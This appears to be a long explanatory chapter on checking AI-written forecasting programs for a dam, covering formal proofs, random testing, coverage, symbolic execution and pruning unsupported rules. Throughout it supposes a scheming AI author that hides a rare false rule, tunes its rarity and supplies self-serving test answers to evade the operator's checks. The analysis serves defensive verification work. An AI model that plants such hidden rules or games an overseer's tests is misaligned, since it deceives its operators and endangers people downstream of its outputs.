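In 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and three universities used the methods of cryptography to formalise a related arrangement. A creative AI system writes code, which runs only if a "boring" AI system analyses it and shows that it will satisfy a written set of rules. The researchers call a system p-complete if its output is acceptable with probability at least p when nobody interferes. It is ε-secure if an adversary can raise the failure rate by at most ε above 1 − p. For example, if p were 0.99 and ε were 0.01, output would be unacceptable at most 2% of the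 time, even with an adversary. The main theorem about the pair concerns a job with two requirements, such as usefulness and harmlessness. If the creative system is complete and secure for one requirement, and the boring system is complete and secure for judging the other, then the pair is complete and secure for both.

The adversary in this framework is a user or an outsider who supplies bad data or instructions. The framework relies on the creative system to write code with enough structure and documentation for the boring system to analyse. The operator cannot count on a scheming creative system to do this. But she can reject any code that the boring system fails to analyse, so if the creative system doesn't cooperate, she loses a program rather than using a bad one.

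The boring system may also be less simple than its name suggests. The researchers describe it as about as complex as the creative one, and say nobody can write usefulness or harmlessness as a computable rule. A proof checker can be tiny because someone has already put the requirement into formal language. That takes one line for "no water disappears" but is very hard for "the valley is safe".

### Guaranteed safe AI

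Proof-carrying code fits into a wider framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

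For the dam, the world model is the reservoir program, the specification is that storage stays below 200 million cubic metres, and the verifier has to show that a proposed gate setting meets that specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider having LLMs write the world model as a program, and rank the possible results by how much safety each would provide. A learned set of causal models that people can only test against known models is at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The set reaches level 3 if human experts fully audit the models.

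When the program's author is untrusted, the framework's protection depends heavily on the audit. Suppose the operator uses the program without fast melt as her world model. She can prove that releasing 5 million cubic metres keeps storage below the limit on the dangerous day, since 185 is less than 200. The proof is valid, but the reservoir still overfills. The framework can protect her against a careless or hostile planner that proposes gate settings, but that protection relies on a program she has reason to doubt.

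Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Where a world model cannot be both accurate and readable, as with human behaviour, it may specify a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then prove safety for all of them. The operator can treat melt this way. On the dangerous day, storage would reach 175 million cubic metres without any melt, and each millimetre of melt adds half a million. Storage therefore stays below 200 million for any melt under 50 millimetres, whatever causes it. Instead of trusting the author's melt formula, she can ask a hydrologist whether this snowpack could lose 50 millimetres in a day, and in the invented catchment it could. The drawback is that a wide enough range would forbid almost every gate setting in spring.

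### Whether a proof reaches the world

Critics of formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs, think its advocates promise too much. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. According to an analysis the essay cites, software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would have left the other 80%.

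The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. He thinks a world model and a verifier only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proven safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a ten-day forecast with daily steps and ε = 0.001, that is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. A reader commenting on the critical essay adds that it attacks the most ambitious claims and passes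 over modest ones, such as the claim that a DNA synthesizer could be proven unable to make certain pathogens.

The formula is less reassuring when an untrusted author has written the model. It needs a limit, ε, on the error for the days the operator is planning, but she would have to take ε from the gauge record, which consists mostly of ordinary days. If the author chose the conditions in which the program is wrong, ε may be close to 1 on the days she is planning. The critics are therefore right about the central difficulty, and it is worse for theories from an untrusted author than for the Mars lander, because nobody on the lander's engineering team was working against it. But the comment is right that narrow properties can be worth proving.

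### Proving that no water disappears

One such property is that storage changes only by inflow minus release. To state it precisely, the operator asks for separate functions for runoff, melt and inflow. She also forbids these functions to use storage or release as inputs, because the weather over the catchment doesn't depend on how full the reservoir is. The core of the program then has this form:

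```python
def inflow(snow, rain, temp):
    return 0.5 * (runoff(snow, rain, temp) + melt(snow, rain, temp))

def next_state(storage, snow, rain, temp, release):
    new_storage = storage + inflow(snow, rain, temp) - release
    return new_storage, snow - melt(snow, rain, temp)
```

The author has to prove that, for every value of the five inputs,

new_storage − storage = inflow(snow, rain, temp) − release.

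The proof replaces new_storage with its definition. The left side becomes storage + inflow − release − storage, the two storage terms cancel, and the right side remains. No step depends on a particular value, so the result holds in any weather, including heavy rain on deep snow, even if the gauge record contains no such day. Tests on a sample of days cannot show that the result holds on every day.

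Rounding can spoil the proof. Computers usually store fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and the two sides may differ in the last digit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* warns that conclusions about neural networks become irrelevant if they treat such numbers as exact. For the reservoir, the author can use exact fractions, which are slower but fast enough for a few lines of arithmetic.

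The property excludes any branch that makes water vanish. Suppose that a program computes 205 million cubic metres for the dangerous day and then subtracts 20 million without counting them as a release. The equation is false on that day, so no valid proof exists, however rare such days are. The property also excludes the program from the previous section that scored well by capping every prediction at 195, since the cap removes 10 million cubic metres from a forecast of 205. Some programs by honest authors fail as well. An author may prevent negative storage by replacing any result below zero with zero, but this creates water, so the author has to limit the release instead.

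For a single reservoir, the operator could write `next_state` herself and leave only runoff and melt to the author. The equation would then hold without further proof. With twenty reservoirs that feed each other, the bookkeeping becomes long enough for an author's proof to be useful.

But the proof doesn't rule out a false inflow formula. On the dangerous day, the earlier program that combines fast melt with the false rule predicts an inflow of 40 million cubic metres. With a release of 5 million, storage rises by 35 million, so the equation balances even though the forecast is 20 million too low. The proof does narrow the operator's search, because any false rule about storage must be in `runoff` or `melt`, or in the conversion between them and inflow.

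### Proving that more rain never lowers inflow

The operator can add a second property, that more rain never lowers predicted inflow when snow and temperature stay the same. In symbols, whenever r₁ ≤ r₂,

inflow(snow, r₁, temp) ≤ inflow(snow, r₂, temp).

In the original program, each extra millimetre of rain adds 0.375 million cubic metres to inflow and nothing reduces it, so the property is easy to prove. The property also excludes many false rules. Suppose heavy rain means more than 50 millimetres and deep snow means more than 200 (both thresholds are invented), and someone adds the false rule to the original program, which has no fast melt. At 5 degrees on 300 millimetres of snow, inflow is then 28 million cubic metres for 48 millimetres of rain but only 16.5 million for 52. The proof fails because the extra rain lowers inflow.

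The program with both the false rule and fast melt gives a different result. The figures below are in millions of cubic metres and use the same snow and temperature.

| | 48 mm of rain | 52 mm of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Runoff from rain | 18 | 6.5 |
| Melt | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted inflow | 28 | 36.5 |
| True inflow | 28 | 49.5 |

This program's runoff drops by almost two thirds, but the increase in melt outweighs the drop, so predicted inflow rises and the program satisfies the property. The operator can catch the false rule by requiring the same property of `runoff` and `melt` separately, which is possible only because she insisted on named quantities from the start. With whole-number inputs, she could also check the property without the author's proof by comparing neighbouring values across all 5.1 million combinations herself.

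Even the stricter version allows wrong programs. A program in which runoff stops rising beyond a certain amount of rain passes, because the property forbids only a fall. The program that leaves out fast melt also passes, since its runoff rises with rain and its melt doesn't depend on rain. The operator could require that melt be at least 60 millimetres on such a day, but only if she already knew about fast melt.

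A required property may also be false of the real world. If another dam upstream holds back water during heavy storms, more rain may lower the inflow, and the requirement would exclude the true theory. Before making a property binding, the operator should ask a hydrologist about possible exceptions, and she should let an author contest it openly with evidence.

### The compiler and the proof checker

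A proof is about the text of a program, but the operator acts on what a machine displays. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The operator also depends on the proof checker and on the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the machine.

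In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can add behaviour that appears in no source code, including the compiler's own. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to compile the next version, so the added behaviour can pass from one version to another while all the source code they read is clean. Such a compiler could make a program give false forecasts even if the program came with a perfect proof.

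David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independently developed compiler. This compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code into a new working compiler, which then translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, the final result should match it bit for bit, provided that compiling always gives the same output for the same input. A match could still mislead if both compilers contained the same added behaviour, which is unlikely if they have separate origins. A match also doesn't show that the source code itself is correct.

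The operator should not use a compiler or proof checker supplied by the author model, and should prefer versions older than the model. Because the domain language is small, two programmers working separately can each write an interpreter for it, a program that runs the theory directly, and the operator can compare the interpreters' results. A proof checker of a few hundred lines is short enough for a person to read in full.

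## Testing predictions, and what rare branches escape

A program can meet the operator's requirements for its form, come with valid proofs, and still contain a wrong formula for melt. Her next check is the acceptance test, which uses days whose weather, gate settings and resulting storage she already knows. The test catches almost any mistake that matters on many days, but it misses most mistakes that matter on very few.

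### What 2,000 correct predictions establish

Suppose the program gets one rule wrong, and the rule matters on a fraction r of the days from which the operator draws her tests. This fraction is the rule's rarity, so a small r means a rare rule. A single random day misses the rule with probability 1 − r. If she draws N days independently, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that every one of them misses the rule is

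P(miss) = (1 − r)^N.

For small r this is very nearly e^(−Nr), so the result depends on Nr, the expected number of test days on which the rule matters. For 2,000 tests the formula gives the following:

| Rarity of the rule | Expected test days that meet it | Chance that all 2,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.135 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

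A rule that matters on one day in 10,000 matters about once in 27 years. A program that gets it wrong still has an 82% chance of a perfect score.

A program that is wrong on a share q of days passes all N tests with probability (1 − q)^N. This probability falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. If a program passes 2,000 tests, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that it is wrong on at most about 0.15% of days drawn in the same way. The 95% describes the test procedure, because a program worse than this would pass every test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular program meets the bound, which also depends on how likely the program was to be bad before the test.

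The guarantee applies only to days drawn in the same way as the test days. Suppose a program is wrong on every day of heavy rain on deep snow and right on all others, and such days make up one in 10,000. Its error rate over all days is 0.01%, well within the guarantee, but its error rate on days of heavy rain on deep snow is 100%. If the operator consults the program mainly in spring storms, the guarantee is no use to her, even though it is true. Correct predictions in drizzle don't constrain what a program does in a storm, because a programmer can include any formula that runs only under conditions drizzle never meets.

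The formula also assumes that the test days are independent, which consecutive days are not. A run of 2,000 days contains only five or six springs, so it provides much less evidence about snowmelt than 2,000 independent days would. The operator should draw her test days at random from as long a record as she has.

Aguilar Martín adds a condition that many pipelines break, which is that the author must finish the program before anyone draws the test cases. When an LLM repairs its program against recorded cases until every one fits, a perfect score on those cases is the reason the loop stopped. A weaker guarantee still holds if the program is short. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, and allowing for the possibility that the author picked any of them to fit the tests gives

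share of wrong cases ≤ ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / N.

A 200-character program is 1,600 bits long, and with N = 2,000 the limit is 56%, which is almost useless to the operator. She does much better by testing the program on days that the author has never seen. In a follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (August 2026) tested 650 programs that had scored perfectly on the data used to write them. Each was run on a fresh sample of the same size, and 40 failed.

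If the author revises a program after a failure, the operator must test the new version on fresh days. If the author submits 100 versions and each is tested on 2,000 fresh days, the guarantee for whichever version passes weakens only from 0.15% to ln(100 × 20)/2,000, or 0.38%. The practical obstacle is finding 200,000 fresh days.

### A program that passed and lost

Aguilar Martín's preprint of July 2026 uses a game to measure how a missed rule affects someone who relies on the program. The game is a small variant of chess, played on 25 squares, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. He added the tie-break rule mentioned earlier, under which the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Random players usually blunder into a result long before that, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but it decided about half of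 the games between competent players.

To pass the acceptance test, a program had to predict every transition correctly in 40 random games. The tie-break rule comes up in about 2.5% of random games, so the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.9747^40, or 36%. To measure the damage precisely, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written stand-in program that was identical to the true game except that it lacked the tie-break. A planner using this program scored 0.404 against the same planner using the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. The baseline, with both planners using the true rules, was 0.495. Each match-up consisted of 2,400 games, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

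Programs that an LLM actually wrote did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from instructions that left out the tie-break rule. In ten cases the rule happened to be absent from the 40 games too, and nine of those programs passed. In the other ten cases the games contained the rule, and none of the programs passed. The nine that passed scored 0.345, perhaps because they had other small faults.

These programs were right about at least 98% of the positions that their own planner visited, because the tie-break matters in few positions. Average accuracy gives every position the same weight, but a single position near the end may decide the game.

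Aguilar Martín combines the two quantities in a simple law,

expected harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N.

A program that lacks the rule loses 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 wins per game. The chance that 40 random test games never contain the rule is 0.36, so the expected harm after such a test is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.033 wins per game. With 200 games, the expected harm drops to 0.0005. The second factor is exact if the games are independent. The first factor is a measurement and applies to one planner against one opponent. The law also doesn't cover programs that lack the rule even though the tests contained it.

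The law would be less worrying if every rule that matters to play came up often, as is the case in many games. Aguilar Martín first looked for the problem in small games with complete instructions and did not find it. He had two LLMs write 30 programs for three games. All 23 that passed the test were also right, or very nearly right, about the positions that a planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he compared one program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. He then tried adding special rules to Connect Four, but every rule that a skilled player could exploit also came up often in random play, so testing on 40 games would have caught it.

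The chess variant differs from Connect Four because skilled and random play reach different positions. Of the skilled games, 43% lasted 100 moves, compared with 3% of the random ones. The operator's situation is more like the chess variant, because she will rely on the program most on the kind of day that is rare in her record.

These results all come from a single author's preprint, and he chose the tie-break because he expected it to cause trouble. The preprint also studies omissions rather than sabotage. The chance that a test misses the fault is calculated the same way for both, but the experiments don't measure how often either occurs.

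### Showing the author more examples

If a program lacks a rule, the operator might send the author some days on which the rule matters. Aguilar Martín tried several kinds of example, but none taught the LLMs the tie-break mentioned earlier. He first supplied 54 positions from real play that showed the tie-break at work, and after 12 rounds of repair the program still matched only 95.9% of its tests. He also gave a larger LLM 120 artificial positions that could not arise in play. In trying to fit them, the LLM damaged rules it had previously got right, and its program's accuracy fell to 0.4%. When he stated the rule in the instructions, the LLM wrote it correctly at the first attempt, and its program played on equal terms with the true game.

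He also found that his own set-up had cut off the error messages before the correct results, so the LLM had seldom seen what it was supposed to predict. He fixed the messages and reran the experiment, but all 12 new programs still lacked the tie-break.

The follow-up qualifies this. It uses simulated motion instead of board games, such as a cart that may run into a wall. When the records contained a collision, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version usually located the wall and wrote the exact rule. Including attempts with a pendulum that had a mechanical stop, they succeeded in 105 of 111. They failed in all 156 attempts when the rule applied inside a region of a plane, such as a disc, and so depended on two coordinates together. In one batch of 76 programs, half replaced the disc with a threshold on a single coordinate.

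Fast melt in the invented catchment also depends on two quantities together, rain and snow, so an honest LLM that sees a few such days might write a rule about heavy rain alone. The comparison is loose, since "heavy rain on deep snow" has a simpler shape than a disc, but it is a reason to state a suspected rule to the author in words instead of relying on examples.

Four of the pendulum programs had a different fault. Each placed the true stop correctly but added a second stop that does not exist, at an angle the recorded swings never reached. Three of the four then passed a fresh test and a further evaluation of 100 runs. Aguilar Martín found the false stops only by comparing each program with the true simulator on a dense grid of positions and speeds. Nobody had a motive to invent a stop, so these were errors, not sabotage.

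A stricter comparison would not have helped either. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted difference between prediction and truth from a billionth to 0.3, and programs without the wall passed equally often at every setting, because they were exactly right away from the wall. Similarly, if a reservoir program matches the gauge to the last litre on ordinary days, that is no evidence that it will be right during storms.

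### Beacon

The July preprint also contains a game called Beacon, which Aguilar Martín designed to make the gap between testing and use as wide as possible. Each of the two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, the player chooses between two moves. One is safe and the other loses at once, depending on the player's own type. A player who knows the rules therefore always survives, and the moves reveal the player's type to anyone watching. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type. The better guess wins, and equally good guesses result in a draw.

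The program under test has to work out the opponent's type from the moves so far. Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that does this correctly until the final round, when it reports the opposite type. A random player survives eight turns with probability 1/256, and both players must survive, so only one random game in 65,536 reaches the final round. He tested the program on 2,000 random games and found no mismatches in 8,156 checks. In 1,200 real games against a correct program, it lost every time, whereas two correct programs always draw.

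The formula predicts this outcome. With r = 1/65,536, the chance that 2,000 random games all miss the final round is 97%. With 20,000 games, the chance is still about three in four.

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted player, the same kind of planner but given the true rules. That game reached the final round. The test now produced 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks, and he rejected the program. It matters that the trusted player used the true rules rather than the candidate program, because a candidate that influences which positions come up can keep the test from reaching the ones it gets wrong.

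A search that needs no trusted player also found the error, after 17 positions. It explored possible games by continuing from the deepest positions reached so far. But Beacon is unusually easy to search, because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves only one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error gives little evidence that there isn't one.

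### Testing on the days that matter

The operator should draw her tests from the situations in which she will use the program. For the dam, these are days when the reservoir is fairly full, snow lies deep and the forecast is bad. She can still include ordinary days by drawing each of her 2,000 tests from such days with probability one half and otherwise from the whole record. A program that passes every test is then wrong on at most 0.3% of the days when she will use it, with the usual 95% confidence. That bound is twice the earlier figure, but it applies to the days she cares about.

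Past use is an imperfect guide if a planner will choose the gate settings. A planner looks for the setting with the best predicted result, so it will favor settings for which the program is wrongly optimistic. In the cart experiment, a large reward lay behind the wall. The program that left out the wall predicted that the cart would roll through, and the planner drove the cart against the wall in every run. Aguilar Martín also calculated where in the cart's world the tests could rule out a large error, assuming that predictions change only gradually. Only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the program without the wall fell within that region.

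The same mechanism works for a hydropower dam. Suppose the planner is set to keep as much water as possible for generating electricity while staying below 200 million cubic metres. If the program understates inflow in one kind of storm, the planner will propose holding water back in that kind of storm, because the program predicts that there is room for it. Before the operator accepts the program, she should therefore run the planner on many forecasts, record which days and settings it queries, and test the program on those. The forecasts have to come from a weather service or her own records, for the same reason that the candidate in Beacon must not choose the positions.

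Aguilar Martín proves a bound on the harm that an error in the program can cause. If harm is measured from 0 to 1 and a planner's choices depend only on the program's answers and a random seed, the harm cannot exceed the probability that the planner queries the program on an input where its answer is wrong. If a planner never queries the program about releases above 50 million cubic metres, for example, wrong predictions for larger releases cause no harm.

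Every output that the operator relies on needs its own test. Aguilar Martín had an LLM write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from the players, but withheld the rule about hiding. The program scored 100% on the test because it predicted every move correctly. Its function for what a player can see was right only 2% of the time, but the test never called that function. The reservoir program returns tomorrow's snow and storage. If the operator tests only storage, a wrong figure for snow passes the test and spoils the forecast for the day after.

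### An author who chooses the rarity

In these experiments, the game determined how rare each rule was. A scheming author can choose a rule's rarity and make r far smaller than 1/N. The operator needs about 3/r tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the rule at least once. For a rule that matters on one ordinary day in a million, the operator would need records of 3 million days, or more than 8,000 years.

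A perfect score is then weak evidence of good faith. Suppose the operator starts with a 15% probability of sabotage, the upper end of her earlier range. If she thinks a saboteur would use a rule that triggers in 1 in 1,000 cases, a perfect score on 2,000 tests lowers her estimate to 2.3%. For a rule that triggers in 1 in 10,000, her estimate falls only to 12.6%, and for one in a million it hardly changes.

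The saboteur faces a constraint of its own, though. The false rule has to stay out of the tests and still act when the operator uses the program. If she draws tests and uses from the same kinds of days, the author cannot have both. Let u be the probability that the rule matters on one such day, and suppose she runs 2,000 tests and later uses the program 100 times. The chance that the rule escapes every test and then acts at least once is

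(1 − u)^2000 × (1 − (1 − u)^100).

The first factor is small when the rule is common, and the second is small when it is rare. The author's chance is highest, at 1.8%, when u is close to 1 in 2,000. In Beacon, where the tests came from random play and the use from skilled play, the corresponding figure was 97%. Whether 1.8% is low enough depends on what lies below the dam, but the limit holds however rare or common the author makes the rule.

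To benefit from this limit, the operator has to choose the test days after the author has delivered the program. Otherwise the author could make the program right on exactly those days. She can save a copy of the program, draw the days with dice or a public lottery number, and keep the list from the author if it will revise the program. New weather is even better, because no author could have seen it, but collecting 2,000 new days takes more than five years. Even then, the author can guess that few of the days will be stormy.

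Large errors also can't be confined to a very narrow range of rainfall if both the program's prediction and the truth change gradually. Suppose that neither changes by more than L for each extra millimetre of rain. The difference between them then changes by at most 2L per millimetre, so an error of size η at one amount of rain must stay above a tolerance ε for at least (η − ε)/2L millimetres on either side. Aguilar Martín proves this for any number of inputs. Using invented values, if L is 1 million cubic metres per millimetre, the error is 20 million cubic metres and the tolerance is 1 million, the error stays above the tolerance for at least 9.5 millimetres each way. Tests spaced 15 millimetres apart would be certain to detect it if the other inputs stayed the same. The operator can check how fast the program's predictions change, but for the real catchment she has to rely on a hydrologist's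 judgement. The invented catchment breaks the condition because its melt triples as soon as rain passes 50 millimetres. Real snowmelt is less likely to change so abruptly.

### Reaching every branch

So far the operator has looked only at the program's inputs and outputs, but she can also check which parts of the code her tests have run. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) defines branch coverage as a measure of whether the tests have run every possible direction at each choice in the code, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of an `if`. Suppose the program contains the false rule about runoff, with the condition `rain > 50 and snow > 200`. If no day in her sample meets that condition, a coverage tool lists the "yes" side as never run.

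This works however rare the branch is, and it is much stronger than random testing against rare branches because the tool doesn't have to reach the branch by chance, only detect that no test did. The operator can then look for tests that reach the branch, ask for its removal, or have the program give no forecast on days that would trigger it. Her domain language should count `min` and `max` as choices too. In the formula `min(snow, 4 * max(temp, 0))`, the result of `max` depends on whether it is freezing and the result of `min` on whether the snow runs out, even though there is no `if`.

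Branch coverage doesn't reveal a missing rule, because there is no branch for a test to reach. The original program, without fast melt, has only those two choices. Two ordinary days, such as a freezing day with deep snow and a warm day with a thin layer, cover them completely. The coverage report then shows 100%, but the program still predicts 185 million cubic metres for the dangerous day.

Running a branch is also easier than checking it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which coverage, the share of code that tests run, was only weakly related to how many faults the tests detected. In mature software, coverage exceeded the share of code that the tests checked by up to 51 percentage points. Suppose the reservoir operator tests only whether the program correctly predicts storage below 200 million, and she runs the test on a stormy day that starts with a nearly empty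 reservoir. The false rule takes 20 million off the forecast, but the forecast is below 200 million either way, so the test runs the rare branch without detecting the error. She should compare the predicted and actual storage figures instead.

A stricter measure is whether the tests fail when the program's behavior is changed. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) presents a tool, Veritas, that alters what a program does at a branch and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them was checking that branch. In one of the paper's examples, the original test ran the relevant branches but missed two such changes, and a new test caught both without running any new branch. For the reservoir program, the operator could change the runoff in the rare branch from a third to a half of the usual amount. If her tests still pass, they don't check whether a third was right.

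### Solving for the inputs

Random weather may take centuries to reach a rare branch, but the operator can calculate what weather would reach it. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) describes symbolic execution as running a program on abstract inputs and turning its behaviour into logical constraints. For the reservoir, the tool starts with symbols instead of numbers for rain, snow and the other inputs. When it reaches the false rule, it splits the run in two. One run continues under the constraint that rain exceeds 50 and snow exceeds 200, and the other under the opposite constraint. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such constraints, then finds an example day for each run. For the rare branch, it might return 51 millimetres of rain on 201 of snow. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver can report that no input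 reaches the branch.

The number of paths to check grows quickly with the number of choices. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains this "path explosion" for KLEE, a widely used tool. Each branch that can go either way adds a path, and so does every further round of a loop, even though it runs the same code. A reservoir program with three independent two-way choices has 8 paths for a single day, so a ten-day forecast has 8^10, or more than a billion. The fixed maximum on loops that the operator set earlier keeps this number finite, but it is still large. She can avoid most of the problem by applying the tool to one day's step and checking longer forecasts by other means.

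*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, lists solving the constraints and modelling the program's surroundings as two other difficulties. The ban on files, network and clock removes the second, because the program has no surroundings to model. The first remains if the formulas are complicated. Gordian, the system in *Defusing Logic Bombs*, uses an LLM for the parts the solver can't handle, for example by having it write code that runs a difficult calculation backwards. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), most earlier attempts to use LLMs in this way dealt with fairly simple programs with few branches. That limitation matters little here, because a reservoir program in a small language is also fairly simple and has few branches.

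The operator does not need to trust the LLM that helps her. If it proposes a day that should reach a branch, she can run the program on that day to check. She should not accept an LLM's claim that no input reaches a branch, because she cannot check it as easily.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The solver produced a day with 51 millimetres of rain on 201 millimetres of snow, but a test also needs the storage that would really follow. Neither the solver nor the program can supply that value. The solver works only from the program's conditions and has no information about snow. Aguilar Martín did not face this problem, because he could get the right answer for any position from the true game or simulator. The operator can get right answers only for days that have happened.

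She must not let the author supply the missing expected results. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) requires a test's expected result to follow from the specification, not from whichever program is available. *All Smoke, No Alarm* notes that the expected results LLMs generate often record what a program does instead of what it should do. Such a test would treat the false rule's 185 million as correct and always pass it. Letting the author also choose the test days makes the problem worse. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* warns that a model that writes both the questions and the answers may look more accurate only because it asks itself easier questions.

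The operator can test the AI-written program against a trusted reference, such as the slower flood model she used before. She can run the reference for any day, including days that never happened. If the inputs are whole numbers, she can compare the two programs on all 5.1 million combinations of snow, rain and temperature and find every difference in inflow, however rare. With more inputs, she can use a solver to look for a day on which their forecasts differ by more than 5 million cubic metres.

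When the two programs disagree, she knows where to look but not which one is right. When they agree, both may still be wrong, because the old model may also lack fast melt, and then both will predict 185. She would hardly need a new program if the old model were right about every storm. The comparison is most useful for catching false rules, since an older model written by someone else is unlikely to contain the same false rule.

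For days that neither the record nor the reference settles, she needs evidence about the real catchment. A neighbouring valley may have had such a storm, or a hydrologist may have measured how fast snow melts under rain. Suppose the hydrologist expects between 40 and 70 millimetres of melt on the dangerous day. Storage would then reach between 195 and 210 million cubic metres. The program's 185 is outside that range, so the operator can reject it without knowing the exact figure.

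## Reading the program and removing rules the data do not support

A reader can object to a rule even when the operator has no correct answer to test it against. Suppose again that the program contains the false rule that runoff drops when heavy rain falls on deep snow, and that no test has run it. A reader can still ask what evidence supports the rule. Nobody has observed such a storm in this valley, so unless a known mechanism explains the drop, there is no reason to believe the rule.

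### One rule at a time

The operator lists every rule and constant in the program and writes next to each the observation or known mechanism that supports it. For the program that contains both the false rule and fast melt, the list looks like this:

| Rule or constant | Support |
|---|---|
| Storage changes by inflow minus release | Conservation of water |
| 1 mm over the catchment is 0.5 million cubic metres | The catchment's area on a map |
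| Three quarters of the rain reaches the reservoir | Rainy days without snow in the record |
| Each degree above freezing melts 4 mm | Warm, dry days with snow in the record |
| Melt cannot exceed the snow on the ground | Conservation of water |
| Melt triples when more than 50 mm of rain falls on more than 200 mm of snow | None in the record |
| Runoff from rain drops to a third under the same conditions | None in the record |

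She and a hydrologist should fill in the right-hand column together, without relying on the program's comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AI reviewers that missed bugs because they trusted misleading comments or descriptions.

She then tests each entry by deleting it. When she deletes an exception, the general rule applies in its place. Without the runoff exception, for example, the program predicts that three quarters of the rain reaches the reservoir in every storm. She runs the shortened program on the whole record and compares its errors with those of the original. If she deletes the rule about 4 millimetres per degree, the program underestimates inflow on every warm day with snow, so the record supports that rule. Deleting either of the exceptions for heavy rain on deep snow doesn't change the prediction for any recorded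 day.

A computer can run this test on every rule, but testing each rule separately can be misleading when two rules have the same effect. Each looks unnecessary because the other still produces that effect, although deleting both would ruin the fit. The operator should therefore remove one rule and repeat the whole test on the remaining rules before removing another. She could try all 128 combinations for a program with seven rules, but a program with 30 rules has more than a billion.

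### Why an unused branch lowers a program's odds

The posterior in the Scientist AI proposal, which halves a theory's starting weight for every additional bit, gives a reason to prefer the shortened program. Suppose the shortened program has L bits and the original has an additional branch of k bits that never runs on the recorded days. The two programs make the same prediction for each of those days, so the data are equally probable under both, and only the lengths matter:

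P(original | data) / P(shortened | data) = 2^(−(L + k)) / 2^(−L) = 2^(−k).

For a branch of 20 bits, the odds against the original are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. The operator can calculate this without estimating the author's honesty.

A branch that does run can make up for its length by improving the fit. Paul Vitányi and Ming Li explain the exchange in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes's rule turns the search for the most probable theory into a search for the smallest value of

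−log₂ P(theory) − log₂ P(data | theory).

With the weights above, the left term is the length of the theory in bits. The right term increases as the theory predicts the data less accurately. A rule is worth keeping if it lowers the right term by more bits than it adds to the left term.

One good observation can justify a rule. Suppose the record did contain a storm with fast melt, and that ordinary forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 million cubic metres (an invented figure). A program without the fast-melt rule would miss that day's gauge reading by 20 million cubic metres, or ten standard deviations. The reading would be about e^50 times less probable under that program than under one that predicts it correctly, a difference of 72 bits. The storm would therefore justify a fast-melt rule up to 72 bits long.

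*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) uses a similar trade-off between length and error to train a system that explains observations with short programs. Training multiplies the error of a program with k steps by λ^k, where λ is greater than 1, and chooses the length with the lowest product. An additional step therefore has to reduce the error by more than a factor of λ, which rules out steps that leave the error unchanged.

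The number of bits needed to encode a rule depends on the language. DreamCoder, a program-writing system that *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) builds on, assigns a probability to every function in its library and multiplies the probabilities of all the functions a program uses, so rarely used functions take more bits. In the operator's small language, a rain threshold between 0 and 200 millimetres takes about 8 bits and a snow threshold between 0 and 500 takes about 9. The false rule therefore takes about 17 bits before it specifies what happens to the runoff, so 20 bits is a low figure for a real exception.

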